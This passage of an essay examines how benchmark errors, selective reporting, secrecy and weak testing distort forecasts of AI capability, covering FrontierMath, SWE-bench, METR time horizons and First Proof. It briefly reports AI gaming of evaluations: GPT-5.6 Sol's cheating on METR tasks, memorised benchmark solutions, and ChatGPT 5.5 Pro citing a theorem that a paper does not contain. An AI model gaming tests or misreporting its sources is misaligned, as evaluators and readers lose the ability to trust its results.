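Automatic marking also depends on a correct answer key, and choosing questions that models fail can raise the share of questions with wrong answers in the key. Suppose that the key is wrong for 10% of the candidate questions. A strong model answers 80% of the other questions correctly but is marked wrong on all of that 10%. If the designers keep only the questions the model is marked wrong on, they keep 18% of the original pool that it answered incorrectly and the 10% with wrong keyed answers, so the key is wrong for more than a third of the finished test.

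FrontierMath shows how far such errors can lower scores. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems and released a new version on 12 June 2026. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed, leaving 338. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the models' ranking stayed much the same, which suggests that correct answers had been marked wrong under the old answer keys.

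Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, reports that GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score rose from about 35% to 72.5% after Epoch AI corrected the benchmark, and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. A rough calculation suggests a smaller share. Of the 50 problems in the old Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed 7. A score of 35% means about 18 correct answers. If GPT-5.5 failed all 19 faulty problems, it solved 18 of the 31 sound ones, or 58%. The errors can therefore explain a rise to about 58%, and the rest may reflect different test conditions, luck, or corrected problems that happened to suit the model.

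The errors also cast doubt on an apparent limit to the models' ability. In Epoch AI's pooled runs of October 2025, 57% of FrontierMath problems had been solved by at least one model. If 42% of the problems were faulty, only 58% were sound. The close match is probably partly a coincidence, since some faulty problems may have had usable answers and models were surely still failing some sound ones. But part of the apparent limit came from faults in the test. A forecaster who now treats old and new scores as one series will overestimate progress, because the jump in June 2026 came from correcting the test rather than from better models.

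Errors in software tests can push scores up or down. OpenAI had people check the bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified before introducing it in August 2024, but stopped recommending it in February 2026. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) lists the faults OpenAI found. Some tests rejected correct fixes that didn't match an unstated detail, such as a function name, and others checked for behaviour the task description never mentioned. Both faults lower scores, but the tasks had also been public for years, so contamination could have raised them.

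The Decoder reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems in OpenAI's audit had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI had picked those 138 because models often failed them, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark's problems would be faulty.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. In July 2026 it found about 30% of the public tasks broken and withdrew its recommendation. Ganhotra reports that scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%, so a model with 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It may have guessed the unstated requirements, the tests may have accepted wrong fixes, or it may have remembered the solutions. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5,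 it noted beside the model's score on this benchmark that labs had seen evidence of memorisation. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI didn't publish which tasks were broken, so nobody outside the company can recalculate the scores.

### Many tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, deals with retirement by combining many benchmarks. Its method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out, uses the same kind of curve as the example above but gives each benchmark *b* its own difficulty *D* and steepness *α*. The score of model *m* is then

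$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where *C* is the model's capability. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known scores together.

Models that have taken more than one test make it possible to compare the tests' difficulty. If both tests have a steepness of 1, and a model scores 88% on an old one and 12% on a new one, the new test is 4 units harder. A later model that took only the new test can then be placed on the same scale as an earlier model that took only the old one. Steady progress appears as a straight line even as benchmarks are replaced, and developers don't all need to report the same ones.

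But the index leaves out any work that nobody has turned into a benchmark, and the mix of subjects affects the result. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives the overall September 2026 scores as 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored 170 on mathematics alone. On software engineering alone, it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167, so an index with more software tests and fewer mathematics tests could have put Fable 5.1 first.

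People now use the index to support much bigger claims than rankings. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, recently spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), and that the pace of the company's progress on the ECI had roughly doubled. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the estimate covers "the kinds of tasks that we can easily measure".

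### How METR fits a time horizon

METR is better known for its chart of models' *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called the chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

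METR first pays professionals to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model several times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and the fit supplies *h* and *β* for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. *β* measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter, each doubling of task length cuts the model's odds of success by about 45%.

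METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, so it doesn't have to define a hard task as one that models fail. The result still depends on who is timed. On a small set of fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes, so contractor times make horizons look longer than they would to an experienced employee. Leaving out people who failed probably makes horizons look shorter. Only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and those who gave up might have needed much more time.

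The original suite had 170 tasks. METR took 97 of them from a collection of software tasks and 7 from a set of machine-learning research problems, and wrote 66 very short ones to measure models from before 2023. All were self-contained and automatically scored. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 in January, adding 73 tasks and dropping 15, mostly because they were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on. The doubling time of the time horizon since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, although METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one. Over two years, a horizon would grow 21-fold at the old rate and 48-fold at the new one.

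When METR added new tasks, it also changed its testing software and re-tested fewer models, but it attributes most of the shift in its estimates to the new tasks and random noise. It suspects that the new tasks came from "a slightly different distribution of difficulty", a natural result of updating the suite without rigid selection criteria. This is one of the few direct measurements of how much task choice can alter a trend, and the effect is large enough to change an AGI forecast based on extrapolation.

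Long tasks are the weakest part of the suite. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those and estimated the rest. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, METR put its time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to put an upper limit on the model's ability, and Opus 4.6 failed few of the tasks in the suite. METR has since warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

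Another problem concerns the shorter tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount each time a task's length doubles. They found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains on METR's chart. Their curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than the usual one. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

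### Would anyone have published a messier trend?

The points on METR's time-horizon chart fall suspiciously close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, even though the first models came from small research teams, the latest came from companies spending billions, and progress came from a different source each time. Perhaps many people tried to measure AI progress in different ways, and only someone who found a neat line thought it worth publishing. This would be the same selection effect as reporting only the best of N attempts.

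Kwa and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the exponential trend is an accident. Without the 66 short tasks that METR wrote for the study, models from 2023 to 2025 still show similar exponential growth, about 20% faster than the long-run rate. The researchers also find similar growth when they weight the tasks or fit the line differently. On SWE-bench Verified, which other people built, horizons also grew exponentially, but they doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The later discovery of leaked solutions weakens that check. These results support exponential growth much better than they support any particular rate.

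METR has also reported that its measure wasn't sound for questions about videos, where the time humans took was a poor guide to which questions AI could answer. Nguyen and Fithian mention this result and cite later work by other researchers who found the same weakness across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A forecaster who extends the software trend to all cognitive work is relying on a relationship that has already failed for some of that work.

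The models released since March 2025 are the best answer to the objection, because choosing a tidy trend can explain why it fits the data that existed at the time, but not why it fits later models. METR found that the models of 2025 kept to the historical pace. Departures from the trend since then have mostly been above it. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, and within weeks Opus 4.6 had reached half that.

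METR says it publishes an estimate once the model is public and METR can stand behind the number. It warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record. This rule can leave out important models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, whose result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating (METR, 2026).

METR extended the measure on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about twice as fast as the original paper's seven months, but no faster than the 89 days METR calculated in January for models released since 2024. The new figure also depends on much longer tasks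 than the old ones. Nguyen and Fithian had warned a month earlier that difficulty might not keep rising with length in the same way. METR would need to check this before anyone could treat a one-week horizon on the new suite as five times a one-day horizon on the old one.

The update also includes tasks that a program can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks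 to remain hard to establish, so for now forecasters have only rough ratings for this kind of work, compared with a precise-looking growth rate for work that can be checked automatically.

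## Filters that hide capability

METR publishes a time horizon only once a model is public, so its chart leaves out whatever AI companies are running privately. Most independent tests have the same gap. If the unreleased models are better, a forecaster who relies on these tests will underestimate what AI can already do. Restrictions on public models, half-hearted testing and critics who collect failures can all add to the underestimate.

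### Models that only their makers can use

Grok 4, then on public sale, scored 11.9% on the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, according to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*. An experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42, or 83%, on proofs marked by three former medallists. OpenAI did not plan to release that model, or one like it, in the following months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that prediction markets had given AI a less than 20% chance of winning gold by the end of the year, on slightly stricter criteria. In June, Tao had said that olympiad problems were too difficult for AI to solve in real time.

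Part of such a gap can come from how much time and help a company gives its model. Google had given its own gold-medal model extra thinking time, good solutions to earlier problems and general hints about olympiad questions.

The gap between public and internal models appeared again in February 2026, in the pilot round of First Proof. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* opened by saying that AI "is not about to replace mathematicians", but the magazine later noted that the companies' internal efforts had vastly outperformed their public models. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten problems, and experts judged about five of its solutions correct, according to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). The claim about replacing mathematicians may still be right, but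 a reader who took it to mean that AI was years away from settling a well-known conjecture was wrong by May, when OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture.

### Sixty-eight conjectures, two months later

FrontierMath Erdős provides a clearer case, because Bloom had fixed the list of conjectures before anyone knew which ones would fall.

| Date in 2026 | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|
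| August | All 68 conjectures are open |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra solves two of them in the official run |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes a Navier–Stokes proof by a newer, unreleased model |
| 21 September | OpenAI says an internal model has resolved more than 100 open problems, but names none |
| 6 October | OpenAI publishes 722 manuscripts |
| 7 October | OpenAI announces that it has withdrawn three of them |
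| 29 October | Epoch AI lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved |

For most of September, the best public test with a known denominator showed a success rate of 3%. Meanwhile, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's model "kept churning out proofs behind closed doors". The test result was accurate for Astra at the budget tested, but a forecaster who used it to estimate what AI could do that month would have guessed too low.

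The size of the underestimate is harder to determine. Adamczewski and Bloom list solutions by anyone, human or machine, and credit OpenAI's release with "many" of the 17 without giving a number. Epoch AI's attempts with Astra had already solved five. In September, nobody outside the companies could have known that the other 12 were within reach.

Three of the 68 conjectures concern the fewest colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. There is one conjecture for each remaining candidate (five, six and seven). *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) examines October manuscripts, including a claimed proof that five colours aren't enough. If the proof is correct, it can count as a solution because it settles the conjecture about five, though it leaves the other two open.

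The 17 solved conjectures out of 68 (25%) don't give the unreleased model's success rate, because it may have solved fewer than 17, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the 68 it tried or what it spent on them. A new run under Epoch AI's rules can no longer measure that rate on the full list, since a model trained after October may have seen the published proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom plan to drop any conjecture solved before a model's training cutoff and compare models on the rest. This protects against contamination but also removes the problems easiest for AI, so scores on the shrinking list will understate progress unless earlier models' scores are recalculated on the same problems.

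### What OpenAI disclosed in October

The release that revealed this ability also hid most of the failures behind it. OpenAI gave some information about how it got the results:

| | Disclosed | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | About 4,000 problems posed | Which ones the model failed to solve |
| Cost | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result, on average | The computing time for each problem |
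| Human help | One fixed procedure for most results, with some exceptions | The full prompts |
| Verification | Lean proofs for many results, and a warning that others may contain errors | Lean proofs for the rest |

The three-hour average covers only results, not failed attempts. If every attempt took that long, 4,000 attempts would have taken 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 families of results. The true figure could be much higher or lower, depending on when OpenAI stopped the unsuccessful attempts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wants the company to publish the problems its model couldn't solve. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes him, in Spanish, as saying, "That is how open science works."

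A list of failures would also help show who chose the problems. According to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, which relays a New York Times report, OpenAI's team built test sets of unsolved problems once its models had mastered olympiad questions, and the October results came from those sets. Some of the questions were very specific or ran against what experts believed, and several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself, and OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked whether it had. If they are right, the 4,000 may include many questions that the model already had an idea how to answer, and a 9% yield would be weaker evidence of capability than the same yield on a list drawn up by an outsider.

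OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt given to one agent. The Free Press Journal mentions two exceptions to the usual procedure, the results on the Riemann zeta function and the Hodge conjecture, and says a person edited the zeta paper for readability. People had played a larger part in August, when they turned the model's arguments into manuscripts with its help, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Engadget reports that Sutherland advises treating claims about a single prompt and agent as unverified until people can use the model and replicate the results.

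Reported verification figures vary. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 solved problems with Lean proofs at release, or 34% of the 372. By late November, about 42% of the main results had such proofs, according to Infobae. OpenAI had promised to add more, which may explain the increase. A company representative said about 50% were released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

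The first errors surfaced within a day. A wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended, so OpenAI withdrew all three. It also revised 14 more, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Together these are 2.4% of the manuscripts, but that figure reflects only the errors people had found by then. Liu describes running OSVerify, a proof-checking agent, on eleven OpenAI preprints. It found a nontrivial mistake in every one, and experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after correction. Liu helped develop agents of this kind and presents the case as one of their successes. A repairable mistake matters little to a forecaster interested in what AI can do at its best, but much more to someone deciding whether a system could work without supervision.

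A Lean proof can also mislead, because it may prove the wrong statement. Fifty of Epoch AI's 68 statements came from a public library called Formal Conjectures, and *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that the library's contributors had merged 511 corrections by 2 October, when it held 3,604 statements. One statement can need several corrections, so these figures don't give the share of statements that were wrong. For the dataset itself, 50 theorems were formalised by hand and reviewed, and AI audits still found mistakes in 11. A badly translated conjecture can be easier than the original, which overstates the model's ability, or harder, which hides it.

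### Abilities held back for safety or profit

OpenAI says it is working to release the October model responsibly but has given no date. A company can withhold a model and still show what it can do. In 2019, OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months, citing the risk of misuse, but it had already published the model's test scores and sample texts. Forecasters lose evidence when a company also withholds the results, or when outsiders can test only a restricted version. If a public model refuses to help with a cyberattack, a tester who records a failure has measured the restriction rather than the model's ability. The company's own staff may be using a version without that restriction.

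Companies also disclose abilities when it suits them commercially. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI says it tried its model on the Millennium Prize Problems, and spent millions of dollars on computing, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. In May, days after OpenAI published a disproof of the unit distance conjecture, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had independently disproved it in a slightly weaker form. Anthropic may have had that ability for some time or may have looked for it only then, but outsiders learned of it after OpenAI published its result.

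Commercial motives can also encourage disclosure. Information Age points out that a reputation for approaching AGI could help OpenAI before its planned stock market launch. So a company's silence about a spectacular ability is some evidence, though weak, that the company lacks it, and even weaker evidence if the ability would worry regulators.

Mathematicians' objections to testing may add another filter. The advisory group that OpenAI consulted wrote on 29 September that it did not endorse testing closed models on difficult open problems, ČT24 reports. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the group also urged companies to publish any results promptly, along with the model, prompts and computing used. Prompt publication would help forecasters learn about new abilities sooner. If companies stopped the testing instead, forecasters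 would know less about unreleased models, although the mathematicians' objections are not motivated by a wish to hide what the models can do.

### Tests that ask too little

A released model can also have abilities that nobody has drawn out. OpenAI published the prompt behind an earlier proof, and Sutherland told Scientific American that most of it served to make the model "actually put in the effort needed to solve the problem". The October prompts seem to have done something similar. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a line telling the model to resolve the problem and present a full solution even if the problem is "open". A tester who leaves out such a line may get only a summary of the literature and conclude that the model can't do the mathematics.

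Liu compares models working alone with the same or closely related models inside agents built for mathematics. GPT-5.5 Pro alone failed to solve a problem about matroids, a kind of combinatorial structure. GPT-5.5 solved it in about five days inside an agent called Danus. GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of a theorem in algebraic geometry called the Hartshorne conjecture, even with an expert's guidance, but found one in 20 hours without help inside another agent, Pharos.

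These examples are also filtered, because Liu selected the comparisons and collaborates with the agents' developers. The agents also had far more time than a chat session allows. The examples show that "the model can't do this" was false in those cases, but not how often an agent succeeds where an earlier attempt failed. A user quoted by thezvi made a similar claim after the October release, saying that agents running Opus 5.5, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved some of the same problems. If this is true, some of the ability that seemed to be available only inside OpenAI was already available to anyone who tried hard enough.

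Even a model's honest admission that it has no answer is hard to interpret. A Stanford mathematician has asked OpenAI's Noam Brown to try the same unsolved problem on each new reasoning model. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better* reports that the models kept returning wrong solutions until the 2025 olympiad model, which recognised that it couldn't solve the problem. Scoring only whether each model solved the problem would have missed that improvement. The same article describes a dispute over an Apple study in which reasoning models stopped early on hard puzzles. Apple's researchers treated this as a failure, while a Spanish team argued that the models had learned to stop when they were stuck.

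### Failures that critics choose

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman, a language researcher then at New York University, argued that researchers who wanted to counter hype had ended up making misleading or false claims about what the best systems couldn't do. One of his examples was a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added a distracting sentence to each passage in a reading test and saw the average score of 16 models fall from 75% to 36%. Later papers cited the study as evidence about language systems in general, although much stronger models had replaced those 16. Bowman warned that such claims leave people less prepared for the effects of more advanced AI and damage researchers' credibility when they point out real harms.

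His examples are out of date, but the mistake is still easy to make. A critic who tries many prompts and posts the worst answer is doing the reverse of reporting the best of N attempts. Suppose a strong model gets 2% of easy questions wrong and a weak model gets 50% wrong. The weak model is 25 times as likely to fail a single question chosen in advance. But if the critic tries 100 questions and reports any failure, the strong model has an 87% chance of producing one, and the weak model is only about 1.15 times as likely to do so.

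AI models' famous inability to count the r's in "strawberry" was real, and it was a fair warning to anyone who trusted chatbots with simple tasks. But Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that researchers at AI companies could already see that the next generation of models would have no trouble with the task.

Other claims about AI's limits have become outdated just as quickly. In May 2026, Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* relayed computer scientist Cal Newport's comments on the unit distance result. Newport guessed that OpenAI's internal model was "massively expensive to prompt" and expected the field to turn to smaller models with more elaborate scaffolding. By August OpenAI was reporting ten results for about $2,000 in tokens, and by October an average of three hours' thinking per result, mostly from one prompt.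 Both figures look better than they should because they leave out failures, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that such results require enormous spending. Newport also compared the company to a drunk looking for his keys under a streetlight, because its most impressive results came from the few areas that suited its methods. That objection still applies, since falling costs in mathematics don't show that the methods work in other areas.

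After the October release, Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote in an article republished by Information Age that a colleague had found one of the papers unintelligible. She had also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the results, and its answer described at least one of them as "a serious hallucination". An unreadable paper is defective, but its proof may still be correct. The chatbot's answer is weaker evidence, since it came from one query to a model that did far worse than Astra on Epoch AI's conjectures. Sutherland, who has criticised the release as sharply as anyone, expects most of the results to be right or repairable.

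### Results that are old on arrival

Even a study with carefully chosen tasks will understate current capability if the models it tested are out of date. Suppose researchers test a model in January, publish in September, and a forecaster reads the paper in December. At METR's 131-day doubling time, the best models' time horizon would have grown 3.6-fold by September and almost sixfold by December. If the researchers reported that models failed half the time on two-hour tasks, the newest models at publication would fail half the time on tasks of about seven hours.

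Publishing online shortens the delay, but results can still go out of date within weeks, as those of FrontierMath Erdős did. In October, Hindustan Times described the remaining Millennium Prize Problems as unsolved. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. He released the proof in Lean, reportedly about 17 million lines long. If the proof holds up, the October description went out of date in about six weeks.

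A forecaster should therefore date a negative result to when the researchers ran the test, and note which model they used and what budget they gave it. Old negative results are most useful when someone reruns the test, as the Stanford mathematician does with his problem.

### Do the filters cancel out?

The filters that exaggerate AI's abilities and those that hide them mostly distort different things, so forecasters can't assume that the two roughly cancel out and take the published record at face value. Selected successes make AI look more reliable and more broadly capable than it is, while secrecy and weak testing delay evidence of the hardest tasks it can do at all.

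Suppose AGI requires AI that can solve very hard problems, which will arrive in 2029, and AI that handles ordinary work reliably, which will arrive in 2034. Secrecy makes the first date look like 2030, and selected successes make the second look like 2032. A forecaster therefore expects AGI in 2032, two years too early. The delay in learning about hard problems doesn't offset this error, because reliability arrives last and so determines when AGI arrives. For a forecast of when AI will first prove a particular conjecture, secrecy makes the date a year too late, and exaggerated reliability does little to correct it.

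Both errors were easy to make within a few weeks because of OpenAI's model. In September, forecasters could underestimate the hardest mathematics AI could do. In October, they had hundreds of results but no list of the failures, so they could overestimate how often the model would succeed on a problem someone else had picked. Averaging September's 3% with October's 9% would correct neither error, because the percentages describe different models, problems and rules.

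The filters can bias the same number in opposite directions. A developer's selective reporting raises an apparent success rate, while an outside tester's small budget lowers it. These errors would cancel only by coincidence, and hidden successes tend to come out sooner than hidden failures. A company that can prove a famous theorem has strong reasons to announce it eventually, and rivals or outside users may prove it first. Nobody has a similar reason to publish the roughly 3,600 problems that OpenAI's model apparently didn't solve, so forecasters may never see them.

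If outsiders always learn about new abilities four months late, they will still get the slope of the trend right, and a forecast based on it will be four months late. A changing delay is more misleading. If the delay shrinks from four months to one over a year, outsiders will see 15 months of progress in 12 and think that AI has sped up by a quarter.

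## What independent evaluations correct

When one company picks the tasks, makes the attempts and decides what to publish, outsiders can't tell how much each choice helped its model. An independent evaluation gives some or all of these decisions to someone else. Five features do most of the work:

| Feature | Filter it removes |
|---|---|
| Organisers fix the tasks before anyone runs a model | Choosing problems after seeing which ones the model solved |
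| Organisers hold the tasks out | Training or tuning on the test questions |
| Every model gets the same harness and budget | Favourable test conditions, undisclosed retries and human help |
| Organisers publish every result | Unreported failures |
| Graders don't know which system produced an answer | Leniency towards a favoured company or model |

Few evaluations have all five. Adamczewski and Bloom, for example, drew FrontierMath Erdős from a public list of problems.

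Keeping test questions secret also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. *Benchmarking is Broken* suggests replacing some questions each round, then publishing the old ones and no longer scoring models on them. Organisers would also publish in advance a *hash* of each question and answer, a short code that would reveal any later change.

### Ten unpublished problems

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, also uses new problems in each round. Its first round, in February 2026, had few controls. The organisers posted ten problems and gave anyone a week to try them. OpenAI's chief scientist said that at least six of his company's solutions were probably correct, but mathematicians soon found possible holes in one of them, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. The Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that some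 submissions were almost impossible to check, and that the organisers couldn't always tell how much a mathematician had guided the AI.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a second round in which the organisers ran every test themselves. Mathematicians contributed problems from their own research that they had solved in at most eight pages and had not published. They agreed not to discuss the problems with any AI system unless its provider kept no data. Another expert checked each human solution.

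The organisers tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt, and three harnesses that academic teams had built around public models. The harnesses were ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, the Moonshot Harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Momus from Princeton. Each system had the same ten problems, a newly rented computer, a 24-hour limit and no human help. ProofCouncil returned nothing on one problem because of errors in OpenAI's service, which left 39 solutions to grade.

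Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard to grade the systems' solutions. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names. Two or three referees read each solution, and the editors then rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as a pass. To separate minor from major errors, the organisers asked referees whether they would trust a competent mathematician to make the correction without anyone checking it.

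| System | Solutions that passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Princeton Momus | 1 of 10 | $1,014 (estimated) |
| At least one of the four | 7 of 10 problems | $9,116 |

The headline result, 7 out of 10 problems, is the best of four systems. Counting solutions instead of problems gives 17 passes out of 39, or 44%. Abouzaid and colleagues published every verdict, so readers can calculate either figure.

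They can also see where the organisers had to use judgement. Abouzaid and colleagues found it plausible that ProofCouncil would have passed the problem it missed, because its main model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, had solved it. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, put the best system's score at "six or seven". In October, First Proof (2026) said in a press release that ProofCouncil's new score of nine was two higher than before, which is true only if the missing answer counts as a success.

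Expert graders caught failures that a quick reader could have missed. On a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a paper for a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, but the paper contained no such theorem. On another problem, its proof depended on a misquoted result, an error that Abouzaid and colleagues thought a non-expert would struggle to find. The referees also found that all three correct solutions to one problem adapted a proof that the problem's contributor had already published for a similar problem. Those solutions passed because they were graded on correctness, but they are weaker evidence of originality than ProofCouncil's proof about a random process, which differed from the human solution and impressed the referees.

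First Proof doesn't have all five features either. It limited time but not spending, and the academic teams brought their own harnesses, so the results compare whole systems rather than models. It also admitted only systems built on public models, so it couldn't measure what companies had in private. Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* notes that Google's Aletheia and the unreleased version of Claude Mythos were absent.

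That headline doesn't account for how the organisers chose the problems. They used only problems that someone had already solved, so the human score was 100% by design. A single mathematician given all ten, mostly outside their own field, might well have done worse than ChatGPT. The organisers had also asked contributors to try their problems on several public models for up to 30 minutes, and none of those models solved any of the final ten. This filter probably lowered the AI scores only slightly, since the organisers dropped just two candidate problems after the trials.

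### Seventy percent on one test and 3% on another

The third round, in October 2026, tested five systems on ten new problems with solutions of up to 12 pages. According to First Proof, GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36, and ProofCouncil, now built mainly on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. MerLean, another academic harness that used Astra, solved only four (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026), so elaborate software doesn't always help. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none.

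Wrong answers could now lose points, while a blank scored zero. Anthropic's entry, Siege, submitted answers to only five problems and got three right. Its score is 3 out of 10 as a measure of how much it can solve, or 3 out of 5 as a measure of how far to trust the answers it gives.

OpenAI's model solved seven problems in ten attempts, two more than its predecessor had solved in June. That is weak evidence of progress on its own, because the result is compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%. The problems and scoring rules had also changed, and *From Solvers to Research* advises against combining the two rounds into one success rate.

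Within about a month, Astra scored 70% on First Proof and 3% on FrontierMath Erdős. Both tests fixed their problems in advance and published the failures. But a mathematician had already found a short solution to each First Proof problem, while nobody who tried the FrontierMath Erdős problems had solved them. An independent evaluation can report how many problems a model attempted, which a company leaves out, but its organisers still choose the kind of problem. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tries to remove that choice by testing models on randomly sampled conjectures, which should come closer to the mix of problems that mathematicians work on.

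### What evaluators can't control

Organisations that test AI models regularly each control part of the process and depend on developers for the rest.

| Evaluator | What it controls | What it can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The problems, harness and budget in its own runs | OpenAI's access to many FrontierMath problems, and faults in developers' services |
| ARC Prize Foundation | The games, and a standard harness for all models | What a developer's own software carries over between steps, which outsiders can't read |
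| METR | The tasks, the human times and the rule for counting a success | Which unreleased models companies let it test, and when |
| UK AI Security Institute | The tests it runs on models before their release | Whether a developer gives it the model, and with which safeguards on |

The last of these, a government body, can get access that most outside evaluators can't. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the institute tested Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The results therefore reflected the model's abilities more than its tendency to refuse, but the institute needed OpenAI's cooperation to get them.

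ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the run that scored 99.9%, at a cost of about $19,000, used a harness that preserves the model's "opaque reasoning state" between requests. The ARC Prize Foundation can compare scores with and without this feature but can't read what the model carries over.

### OpenAI's share of FrontierMath

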